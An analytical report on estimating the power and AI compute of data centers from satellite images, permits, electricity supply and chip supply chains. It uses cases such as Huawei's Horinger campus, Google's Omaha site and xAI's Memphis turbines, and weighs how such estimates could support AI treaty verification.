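Epoch illustrates its cooling model with a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The picture shows a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter, and the model puts their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gives the towers' maximum flow as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute counts as one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts:

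144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but they describe different equipment. The flow of 144,480 gallons a minute is the total for 14 towers in two buildings, according to *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft document from Nebraska's environmental regulator, NDEE. Each tower has two cells, or sections with their own fan, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons a minute. One building with seven towers therefore has half the flow and about 106 MW of cooling.

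Epoch's caption probably gives the capacity of both buildings beside a picture of one. Otherwise, the model overestimated the building's capacity by a factor of two. Dividing 210.5 MW among 28 fans gives 7.5 MW per fan, close to the 7.6 MW calculated from the permit's flow. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's entry in the database, also lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, which would make little sense if one building had 210.5 MW of cooling. If the caption is wrong, the model's estimate was very accurate.

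Even 106 MW of cooling is a lot for 79 MW of computers. It implies an overhead of 1.34, above the 1.2 that Epoch normally assumes for the whole facility at companies such as Google. One spare tower could explain the difference, because the overhead would be 1.15 with six of the seven towers in use. Operators keep spare cooling units, and an analyst counting from above cannot tell a spare from one in regular use unless the fans are moving.

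The permit is also a weaker check than it appears, because it records the flow of water but not how much the water cools, and the heat removed depends on both. The industry convention is to assume a drop of 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius). Towers that cooled the same water by 15 degrees Fahrenheit would remove 50% more heat. Epoch similarly warns that a unit's actual capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

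Permits reveal plans before there are buildings to photograph. In May 2026 the land where Epoch expects two more Omaha buildings was cleared but still empty. In July the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment published a notice, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, proposing to allow 24 more two-cell cooling towers and 76 more generators of the site's main types. Some of these towers may belong to a third building, which was nearly complete. If all 24 new towers are the same size as the existing ones, they would add about 363 MW of cooling, compared with 212 MW in the first two buildings. The notice lists Westwood Solutions as the applicant and doesn't mention Google, so an observer has to use the address to connect the company with the site.

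### How far off the cooling model can be

Epoch reports that its model's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it found the true cooling capacity. At other sites, it compared the estimates with other figures, such as the IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and they ranged from 77 to 118 percent of those figures. Further analysis suggested that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that would put the true value between 71 and 140 MW.

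These figures may overstate the model's accuracy. Its largest error was originally higher, and Epoch then adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the range of 77 to 118 percent does not measure how well it would perform at a new site. Some of the reference figures are also estimates. A fairer test would be to publish predictions for new data centers before their operators disclose the sites' power.

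Using several types of evidence helps. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch has six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports and others from Epoch's own cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Crusoe, the site's developer, had published power and chip figures. A secretive host would not publish such figures, so an observer would have to rely on the cooling model, with less evidence to correct it.

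The model's worst published failure was at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and the model gave a result of 1.5 gigawatts, about ten times the power of one of the Abilene buildings. Epoch noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that doubled the estimate for an ordinary site might have looked plausible and gone unnoticed.

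Epoch does not use its cooling model to estimate the power of Amazon's standard data centers, because their cooling system is hard to analyze from above. An observer has to estimate their power in another way or leave tens of thousands of chips per building out of the total.

Floor area is a poor guide to a site's computing capacity. Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, based on a visit in August 2026, reports that China's Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Zhengzhou, occupies a hall of only about 2,000 square meters. The chips sit in a liquid that boils to carry off heat, so operators can pack them closely. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and 100,000 Chinese chips may be equivalent to far fewer H100s. But an observer who assumed the density of an ordinary data center would still badly underestimate the capacity of a hall like this one.

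### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The most detailed public estimate for a Chinese site is of a campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's compute from satellite images and public documents. Land clearing began in October 2023. The campus has West, South and North zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, and Huawei's documents indicate that it contains servers designed for training and running large models.

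Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because it had so little cooling. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building there had three cooling towers and several small chillers on the roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. Two buildings in the South zone had many more of both. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the North buildings were probably not just waiting for a delivery. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so a large AI cluster in the North zone is unlikely, though a small number of AI servers could still be there. An observer relying on floor area would have counted these buildings the same as the others.

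That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 MW. Xataka reports that Epoch compared this with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators.

Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's database entry for the campus, *Huawei Horinger*, gives the evidence and amounts for each.

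| Building | Zone | Start of operation | Evidence | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | Complete building, moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | Complete building, moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | Complete building, moving fans | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (expected) | Official completion filing in September | 46 MW | 23,000 |

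The four buildings total 216 MW rather than 286 MW because Epoch also multiplies the capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. Without Building 2, the total is 170 MW. The 76 percent is an average for the whole zone, so Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. If every rack were in use, the three running buildings would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

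Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimate that Building 1 holds a mixture of Ascend 910C and older 910B chips, and that the other buildings hold only 910Cs. Across all the buildings, they estimate that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are in operation.

Dividing Horinger's 170 MW by its 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910C chips, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, and draws nearly 600 kilowatts, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. That is 1.56 kilowatts per chip, within 4 percent of the Horinger figure, which supports the conversion from power to chips but doesn't confirm the 170 MW figure.

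Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s, based on Huawei's disclosures. The operating chips therefore amount to 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed this capacity. One is another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, and the other is a data center in Ulanqab owned by the company VNET.

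Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that they rank as the world's largest, has about 1.1 million H100e, or about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 chips count for about 2.5 H100e each. If Colossus 2 contained only these chips, it would have about 450,000, four times as many as Horinger, and each would be about three and a half times as fast as the average Huawei chip. Even at the top of the interval for Horinger, Colossus 2 would have eight times as much compute.

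The interval matters much more for what Horinger could do. With chips at 40 percent of peak speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 90 days on 81,000 H100e, compared with 203 days at the bottom of the interval and 52 days at the top. These estimates assume that buildings in two separate zones could work on a single model without losing much speed.

### Which step adds most of the error

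For Horinger, the steps after the power estimate contribute somewhat more error than the power estimate does. An 80 percent chance that the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 corresponds to a 90 percent chance that it is within a factor of about 1.5, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The published interval for the site's compute, 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, spans about a factor of 2 in each direction. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the power estimate accounts for about 40 percent of the total variance, and the other 60 percent comes from uncertainties such as the share of racks in use and the chips inside them. This division is rough because the published interval is lopsided and the factor of 1.4 describes Epoch's sites in general.

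The balance changes when the observer doesn't know the type of chip. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for the three running buildings at Horinger.

| Step | Assumption used | Alternative | Result in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power from cooling | 170 MW | 1.4 times lower or higher | 58,000 to 113,000 |
| Share of racks in use | 76 percent | 100 percent | 107,000 |
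| Type of chip | Mostly Ascend 910C | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 |
| Type of chip | Mostly Ascend 910C | Nvidia's latest chips | About 200,000 |

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. Its row is based on Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. The site has 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts its compute at 32,000 H100e because it estimates that the site uses H20s. The last row uses a SemiAnalysis estimate, reported by Xataka, that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. Those chips provide six times as much compute as the H20 for the same power.

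Google's site in Omaha shows the same effect with American chips. Epoch gives each of its five buildings 79 MW of IT power, so they would look the same to an observer measuring only heat. But Epoch estimates 40,000 H100e for the building that opened in April 2024, 48,000 for the one that opened in November 2024 and 111,000 for the one it expected to start in June 2026. It projects 304,000 and 401,000 for the two planned for 2028.

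Newer chips don't always provide more H100e per megawatt. Epoch expects Building 6 at Horinger to open in early 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, adding 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e. With 76 percent of the building's planned 100,000 chips installed, each chip would count for about half an H100e, less than a 910C. An observer who applied the general efficiency trend to a Huawei site would overestimate its compute.

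Estimated computing capacity per megawatt also varies, without explanation, between sites with the same chip. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists 123,000 H100e and 221 MW, or about 560 H100e per megawatt, for a site that Epoch AI estimates uses Ascend 910C chips. The figure is about 480 for the two running buildings at Horinger that have only 910Cs. This gap of about 15 percent must come from other assumptions, and it is small compared with the uncertainty about the type of chip.

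Knowing who owns the site greatly reduces that uncertainty. Huawei makes AI chips, has trouble buying Nvidia's and has good reason to use its own, so it is fairly safe to assume that the Horinger site uses Ascend chips. The same assumption would be less safe for a company such as Alibaba or ByteDance, which buys from several suppliers and might have smuggled chips.

An observer may want to compare the chips it has located with the chips the host could have. If it uses the same sales estimates for both, an error in them will affect both sides of the comparison. Epoch has met this problem in its own data, because it derives its figures for the chips xAI owns from its analysis of xAI's data centers. It says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when estimating what a site contains. The overlap is limited at Horinger, because the number of chips is estimated from the cooling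 and sales determine only the mix.

### Signs that a site is running

Cooling equipment shows how much power a building could use, but a finished building may stand empty for months. Analysts therefore look for signs that the machines are on, starting with the outside of the building. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye checked that the cooling, backup generators and parking lots were complete and that construction had stopped.

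Moving fans are stronger evidence that a building is running. Many satellites record the colors in an image a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade appears in a different place in each color, leaving a colored ghost over the fan. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats ghosts on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings at a Meta site in Utah were running, and counts 151,000 H100e there. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* counts no compute at another Meta site, where only a few fans showed ghosts and construction equipment was still around. This caution is reasonable because technicians test fans before a building opens, but an observer using a lower threshold would have counted Huntsville months earlier.

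Vapor above cooling towers can also help show whether a building is running at full capacity. An image from March 5, 2026, showed what appeared to be condensed vapor above some of the cooling towers on Building 1 at Horinger. Epoch saw none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing, and concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. Vapor condenses into a visible cloud more easily in cold air, so its absence would be much weaker evidence in July than in winter.

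These signs can date a building's start only to within the gap between images. Building 4 had no vapor on March 5 and moving fans on May 12, so it could have started at any time in those ten weeks. Epoch had seven high-resolution images of Horinger from the whole construction period. For Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch mostly relied on construction progress, and judged that the first two were running six to eight months after their roofs were complete. For Building 2 at Horinger, it assumed that installing the servers took three months after the official completion filing.

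Moving fans and vapor also don't show how heavily the chips are being used, because fans run at partial load and a building with only a third of its servers installed still needs cooling. Thermal images can reveal more because they record the heat itself. SatVu's image of a cryptocurrency mine has pixels 3.5 meters across. DataCentreNews UK, citing the company's own statements, reports that SatVu can take such images by day and night and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. That would let an observer see whether a site ran around the clock, as a large training run would.

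SatVu does not estimate the mine's power from the image or compare the image with meter readings, and there seems to be no published independent test of its images on data centers. Estimating power from thermal images would be difficult. A fan 5.5 meters wide spans fewer than two of SatVu's pixels, so an image can show that a tower is warm but is too coarse to compare individual fans. Evaporative towers also lose most of their heat in water vapor, so a tower removing 15 MW may not look much hotter than one removing 8 MW. Wind and air temperature affect how hot a tower looks too.

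A useful test would have analysts estimate data centers' power use from thermal images taken at different loads, then compare the estimates with hourly meter readings the analysts had not seen. Until someone publishes such a test, an observer can treat thermal images as evidence that a building is on, and perhaps of which sections are on.

Where the airspace is open, Epoch also uses thermal images and video from drones to help determine when a site starts running and identify its cooling and power equipment.

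### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, AI compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, they held that the number of chips, their type and a site's electricity consumption were all difficult to determine from images. The study accepts that ordinary satellite images cannot show chips or other indoor hardware, but argues that they can check construction independently and support broad estimates of capacity.

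Epoch AI claimed more boldly when it launched its database a year later that analysts could estimate a data center's capacity within surprisingly narrow margins. Its evidence is fairly good for the power a large site could use. A factor of 1.4 is narrow enough to distinguish a 50 MW building from a 150 MW one, and the Omaha permit supports the model once the number of buildings is corrected. Heim and Pilz's doubt about actual consumption is harder to dismiss, because a count of cooling units gives only the maximum, and signs of operation mostly show only that a building is on.

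Heim and Pilz were right about the type of chip, and Epoch's method doesn't contradict them. Epoch gets the type from company statements, ownership and sales data, and its estimate of the number of chips depends on the type. Epoch in effect replies that satellite images become much more useful when combined with other records, which is true as long as those records exist.

At Horinger, the images showed Cottier and Bye four complete buildings with dense cooling, a combined capacity of 286 MW and approximate start dates for three of them. Documents and sales data showed what the servers were for, the share of racks in use, the type of chip and that Building 2 was complete. If Huawei and the local authorities had published none of this, an observer would have known only that the three running buildings could use up to about 224 MW. With full racks, that would mean 42,000 H100e if the chips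 were H20s, 107,000 if they were mostly Ascend 910Cs and about 270,000 if Huawei had somehow obtained Nvidia's latest chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the campus nearly six months with H20s and about four weeks with Nvidia's latest.

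## What electricity supply reveals

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so an observer can estimate its power use from its electricity supply and compare the result with an estimate from its cooling equipment. At Horinger the two estimates were close. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Public satellite images already show such lines running to aluminum smelters and desalination plants.

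The utility's meters record a site's load directly. An observer who can't read them has to estimate the load from the size of the site's electrical equipment, which limits how much power the site can draw, and from whatever the host still publishes.

### Lines and transformers

Most transmission lines carry alternating current in circuits of three wires, or three bundles of wires. The power one circuit can deliver is approximately

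power = √3 × voltage × current

The observer can estimate the voltage from the size of the equipment, because higher voltages need longer insulators, taller towers and a wider cleared strip of land. Each country uses only a few standard voltages, so a rough measurement is often enough to pick the right one. The current is harder to estimate. Too much current makes a wire heat up and sag, so the limit depends on how thick the wires are and how many are in each bundle.

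At 800 amps, a 110-kilovolt circuit delivers about 150 MW and a 220-kilovolt circuit about 305 MW. A site with two 220-kilovolt circuits could therefore draw up to 610 MW. But data center operators usually want enough spare capacity to keep running when one circuit fails, so the load should stay below 305 MW. An observer can't tell from outside whether the operator kept that spare capacity, so the estimate can be off by a factor of two even if the voltage and current are right.

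Transformers, which step the voltage down for the site, raise the same problem. Analysts estimate their capacity by comparing them with units of known size, as they did for the third substation at Colossus in Memphis. Four transformers of 100 MW each could supply 400 MW, or 300 MW if one is a spare. The operator may also have sized the substation for the finished campus when only one building is running. Where the transformers are indoors, as they often are in China, analysts have only the incoming lines and the size of the building to work from.

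A host could bury the power lines. Scher and colleagues think this would take a long time, that satellite images would show the digging, and that large data centers with buried supply probably don't exist now. They report no search of existing sites to support that last judgment, and a cable buried years ago would leave little visible trace.

Power cables to a seabed data center would be hard to lay unnoticed. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and only a few of those can lay power cables big enough for hundreds of megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Radar satellites can identify such ships even if they switch off their tracking signals. However, the paper notes that a cable laid before anyone was watching, or alongside ordinary commercial work, would attract no attention.

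### What the host can withhold

| Evidence | What it shows | If the host stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, towers and outdoor substations | The most power a site could draw | Satellites still show it |
| Power plants beside a site | Possible supply from outside the public grid | Satellites still show it |
| Notices for new lines and substations | Planned voltage and capacity, sometimes the customer | The host can stop publishing |
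| Regional electricity statistics | Total consumption and its growth | The host can stop publishing, or alter the figures |
| Connection contracts | Power reserved for the site | Usually confidential, so the observer needs espionage |
| Hourly meter readings | Actual load | Confidential, so the observer needs espionage |

Notices are most useful before construction, when there is nothing to photograph. Once a site is built, only meter readings can show whether it is busy or half-empty.

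Wasil and colleagues describe two ways to learn how much electricity is being used without the host's permission. Spies could steal the grid operator's data, or the observer could use devices that measure activity on the grid. Someone would probably have to place such a device near the right line, which would also require a covert operation on the host's territory.

Wasil and colleagues think an accurate figure for a site's energy use would give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP it had performed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that uses 1.59 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and runs at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year in 8-bit operations, enough for five training runs the size of Grok 4's. In 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs about half as fast, the total would be about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for two and a half such runs. The observer also needs to know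 the type of chip, so perfect meter readings could still leave a large error.

### One gigawatt in a region's statistics

A data center that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh

Smelting a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so 8.76 TWh would make about 626,000 tonnes, the yearly output of a large smelter. A data center of this size would therefore be among a region's biggest electricity users, alongside smelters and steelworks. An observer who knew the consumption of each large user would notice a new one immediately.

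The regional total is much less informative. Inner Mongolia uses roughly 500 TWh a year, and a 1 gigawatt data center running constantly at full load would use 8.76 TWh, under 2 percent of that. If the region's consumption grew by 5 percent a year, the data center would account for about four months' growth. The three buildings running at Horinger, with 170 MW of IT power, use about 1.5 TWh a year at full load, or 0.3 percent of the regional total.

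Whether a load stands out depends on how well the observer can predict the total without it:

smallest noticeable load = 2 × forecast error × yearly consumption ÷ 8,760 hours

The factor of 2 limits false alarms from ordinary forecasting errors. With an illustrative forecast error of 2 percent, the smallest noticeable load would be about 2.3 GW in Inner Mongolia and about 90 MW in a city that uses 20 TWh a year. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore be noticeable in the city's figures but not in the region's. A host could hide the cluster by publishing only regional statistics.

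The host could also falsify its electricity figures. Wasil and colleagues mention economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested that officials had exaggerated the growth. That comparison worked because officials had less reason to change the electricity figures. They would have a reason if a rival was using those figures to look for data centers.

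Where electricity statistics are missing, satellite images of lights at night can provide a rough estimate of consumption. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (2022), a review, cites several studies that use this method, including one of Chinese cities. The method suits homes and streets, but it would capture almost none of a data center's consumption, because a data center can use as much power as a city while giving off little light outdoors.

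### The flat load and what else looks like it

If the observer did obtain hourly meter readings, it would look for a high, nearly constant load. A data center's servers and cooling run around the clock, whereas offices and shops use much more power by day than at night.

Many other customers have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses. American energy officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. The biggest draw up to 500 MW, as much as a very large AI site.

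Other evidence can rule out some of these. A smelter has pot rooms hundreds of meters long and needs steady deliveries of alumina. A cold store uses more power on hot afternoons. Many cryptocurrency miners shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive, which a company in the middle of a training run would be reluctant to do. But a cryptocurrency mine and an AI data center can look alike from above and use electricity in similar ways, and a cautious host could have its AI site copy the miners' shutdowns.

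Smaller data centers are harder to identify because far more sites draw similar amounts of power. Above 10 MW, the candidates are the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide mentioned earlier, plus mines and factories. Above 1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten can narrow the number of data centers only to between 1,325 and 30,000, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration draw similar amounts. At 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100e, the site is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers, and its load has no feature that would single it out. Better meters don't solve this, because the readings are alike.

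Faster power readings might reveal training, because they would pick up the rhythm of chips training a model together, which hourly figures average away. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm even when the operator hides the training within other declared work. The method uses a Viterbi detector, an algorithm that searches noisy data for the most likely path of a slowly changing signal. The paper finds it robust to many ways of disguising the rhythm.

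This result is stronger than Scher and Thiergart expected. They doubted that power readings could show what kind of work a site was doing if a well-equipped state tried to hide it. The result is most useful where a verifier already has a meter at a declared site. An outside observer would first have to get a meter there, or detect the rhythm in the site's power use from farther away, where it is mixed with other demand on the grid. Batteries at the site could also smooth the swings before they reached an outside line.

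### Counting gas turbines in Memphis

The utility's readings never include behind-the-meter power, which an operator generates for itself instead of drawing from the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider it a relatively easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. The best-documented case, at xAI's data centers around Memphis, suggests that an operator can avoid the meter more easily than it can hide the power plant.

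Photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines at Colossus 1 with a combined capacity of 422 MW, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. That is close to the 425 MW of a public gas plant in nearby Brownsville. The photographs couldn't show how many turbines were running. Days later the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were, and the center, an environmental law group, sent up a second plane with a thermal camera. Its images of April 24 showed more than 30 in operation, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Gas Outlook puts the number emitting heat at 33.

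If all the turbines were the same size and ran at full power, 33 of them would have produced about 398 MW, enough to supply roughly 196,000 to 229,000 H100s with their cooling and other overheads. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* later reported that the site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The agreement is partly luck, since the site also had a grid connection and a hot exhaust stack doesn't show how much power a turbine is producing.

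The company did the same on a larger scale for Colossus 2. The data center is in Tennessee, but its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so an analyst who examined only the data center's grounds would have missed them. Neighbors' noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign that the turbines were running. Turbine counts then rose quickly.

| Date (2026) | Turbines at Southaven | Basis |
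|---|---|---|
| January | 27 | xAI's statement |
| Late January | At least 15 running | Thermal drone images |
| May | 33 without permits | Lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights group |
| May | 46 | State regulator |
| June | 60 | State regulator |
| July | 69 | State regulator |

The drone images come from *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. Public records that Floodlight obtained showed that 18 of the 27 turbines had run at some point since November, while the drone recorded 15 running at one moment. An observer with a single thermal image would have undercounted the turbines in use.

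The drone flight was difficult even in the United States. In *Inside the reporting*, the reporter, Evan Simon, tells Gillies that he first tried a nearby park, where airspace rules kept the drone too low to see over the trees. He then flew it from the backyard of a woman who lived across the street from the plant. Three experts examined the images before Floodlight published the count. A foreign observer could not do this in a country that controls its airspace and its residents, and would need thermal satellites instead. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than its surroundings, so a running stack should be much easier to pick out than a warm cooling tower.

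The lawsuit's turbine count for May was 13 below the regulator's, and the company's own count was soon even further below it. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a count from the regulator's emails that was probably a few weeks old, because it is almost the same as the June figure. The site went from 27 turbines to 69 within half a year. Because turbines can arrive on trailers, an observer needs recent images to keep the count current.

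Turbine counts are also a poor guide to power capacity. The 69 turbines at Southaven had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, an average of 26 MW each, compared with 12 MW at Colossus 1. An analyst who applied the Colossus 1 average to Southaven would have estimated about 830 MW, less than half the true capacity. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* described units that can produce up to 50 MW each. An observer therefore has to identify each turbine's model from its dimensions or a permit.

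Capacity in turn exceeds the load. Colossus 2 needs a little over 1.2 gigawatts, about two-thirds of what the temporary turbines could produce in July. In late 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, connected the site to its grid. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's claim that the connection will add almost a gigawatt, which the power company did not confirm. Together with the turbines, that would bring supply to nearly 2.8 gigawatts, far more than the 1.7 gigawatts the site would reach after its planned expansion. But much of the new supply will replace the old, because SpaceX has agreed to remove the temporary turbines.

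### Exhaust and fuel

Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure. A Southern Environmental Law Center timeline cites a study based on NASA data that found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide in the Memphis area after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024. A change that small is hard to attribute to one site in an industrial city, and the researchers already knew where the turbines were.

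Pollution is also a poor measure of how much power a site generates. In court, the NAACP estimated that the Southaven site would emit about 26 times as much nitrogen oxides as the Tennessee Valley Authority's Allen gas plant in Memphis. Most of that difference must come from the type of turbine and its pollution controls, since Southaven has nowhere near 26 times Allen's capacity. A host that installed good controls could generate just as much electricity with a small fraction of the detectable pollution.

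Fuel is more tightly linked to the electricity produced:

fuel needed = electricity ÷ (efficiency × energy content of the fuel)

| Fuel for 1 GW, running continuously | Assumed efficiency | Assumed energy content | Needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas, simple turbines | 38 percent | 10 kWh per cubic meter | 6.3 million cubic meters |
| Coal | 40 percent | 6.5 kWh per kilogram | About 9,200 tonnes |
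| Diesel | 40 percent | 10 kWh per liter | 6 million liters |

A 1 GW site would burn roughly one long freight train of coal a day, or about 200 tank trucks of diesel. Satellites can see trains, coal heaps and lines of trucks, and counting deliveries over a month gives the energy used, which a turbine count can't. Gas is easier to hide because it comes through a pipe. Digging a new pipeline leaves a visible strip across the landscape, but a site beside an existing pipeline may need only a short branch. A 10 MW site could run on two diesel trucks a day, which would be easy to miss.

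### Wind, batteries and small reactors

Wind power needs no fuel and produces no exhaust, but it takes up a lot of land. With turbines that average 35 percent of their capacity, an off-grid site would need about 2.9 gigawatts of them to average 1 gigawatt, or nearly 480 turbines of 6 megawatts each. To get through one windless day, it would also need 24 gigawatt-hours of storage, or about 4,800 battery containers of 5 megawatt-hours each. Wind farms are common in northern China, so the turbines wouldn't look suspicious there, but thousands of battery containers beside a windowless building would.

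Few operators are trying this. Roughly three-quarters of the power that American data centers plan to generate for themselves comes from natural gas, according to a report from the research firm Cleanview cited by Floodlight. The report's author doesn't expect renewables to contribute before 2028 and says nuclear power is a decade away.

A reactor would remove the exhaust and nearly all the fuel deliveries, and navies have long fitted compact ones into submarines. But the site would have much more heat to get rid of. A reactor typically turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so one that supplied 125 MW would give off another 250 MW as waste heat. The data center would add 125 MW, so the site would shed three times as much heat as one on the public grid. On a coast, the host could put that heat into the sea, but inland it would need more cooling towers, which analysts look for first.

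### Whether China's ample power makes hiding easier

The Memphis turbines were installed because the grid couldn't deliver enough power in time. Scientific American describes electricity as the constraint on American data centers in 2026. It cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that data centers' share of US electricity consumption will rise from 4 or 5 percent to between 9 and 17 percent by 2030. In March 2026 the White House asked AI companies to pledge to "build, bring, or buy" their own power. An observer can therefore expect more private power plants in the United States, which are large enough to photograph.

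China generates roughly 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, more than twice as much as the United States, and its developers can get grid connections more easily. A one-gigawatt load running all year would use less than a tenth of a percent of that total. A Chinese operator with a secret project would have less reason to install dozens of turbines on site, and could choose an industrial zone with existing lines and substations for heavy industry, or even take over a closed factory's connection. Both differences make hiding easier.

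Even where electricity is cheap and plentiful, a 200 MW data center needs high-voltage lines and transformers, and its cooling equipment is as large as that of any other data center its size. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a host could avoid the lines by putting the data center inside a power plant. Its cooling towers would stand among the plant's own, and only a fall in the power leaving the plant would reveal it. To detect that fall, an observer would need the grid operator's records or a sensor on the outgoing lines.

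Chinese chips make a cluster harder to hide because they need more power for the same compute. At Horinger's rate of about 480 H100e per megawatt, a cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about 210 MW of IT power. A cluster of the same capacity built from Nvidia's latest chips would need about 85 MW. China can easily spare the additional 125 MW, but the operator would have to bring it to the site and remove the heat.

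## Counting the chips a country makes and buys

Counting site by site gives only a minimum for a host's compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted the computing power of known AI clusters by country and described the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about the rest. Counting the chips a host makes and buys also includes those at sites nobody has found, though it doesn't show where they are.

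### Why outsiders can count chips

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto wafers, thin disks of silicon 300 millimeters across. They then cut each wafer into rectangles called dies. Logic dies do the calculations. A packaging plant mounts one or more of them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic dies running.

Very few companies can do each of these steps for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates advanced packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

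Because there are so few suppliers, analysts can learn a lot about total output from their accounts. Epoch AI estimates the number of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reported capacity, and memory from manufacturers' disclosures and estimates of market share. It then compares this supply with the components that known chip sales must have used, allowing for the time each component takes to make. The comparison can rule out some chip counts, such as one that would require more memory than the world had produced.

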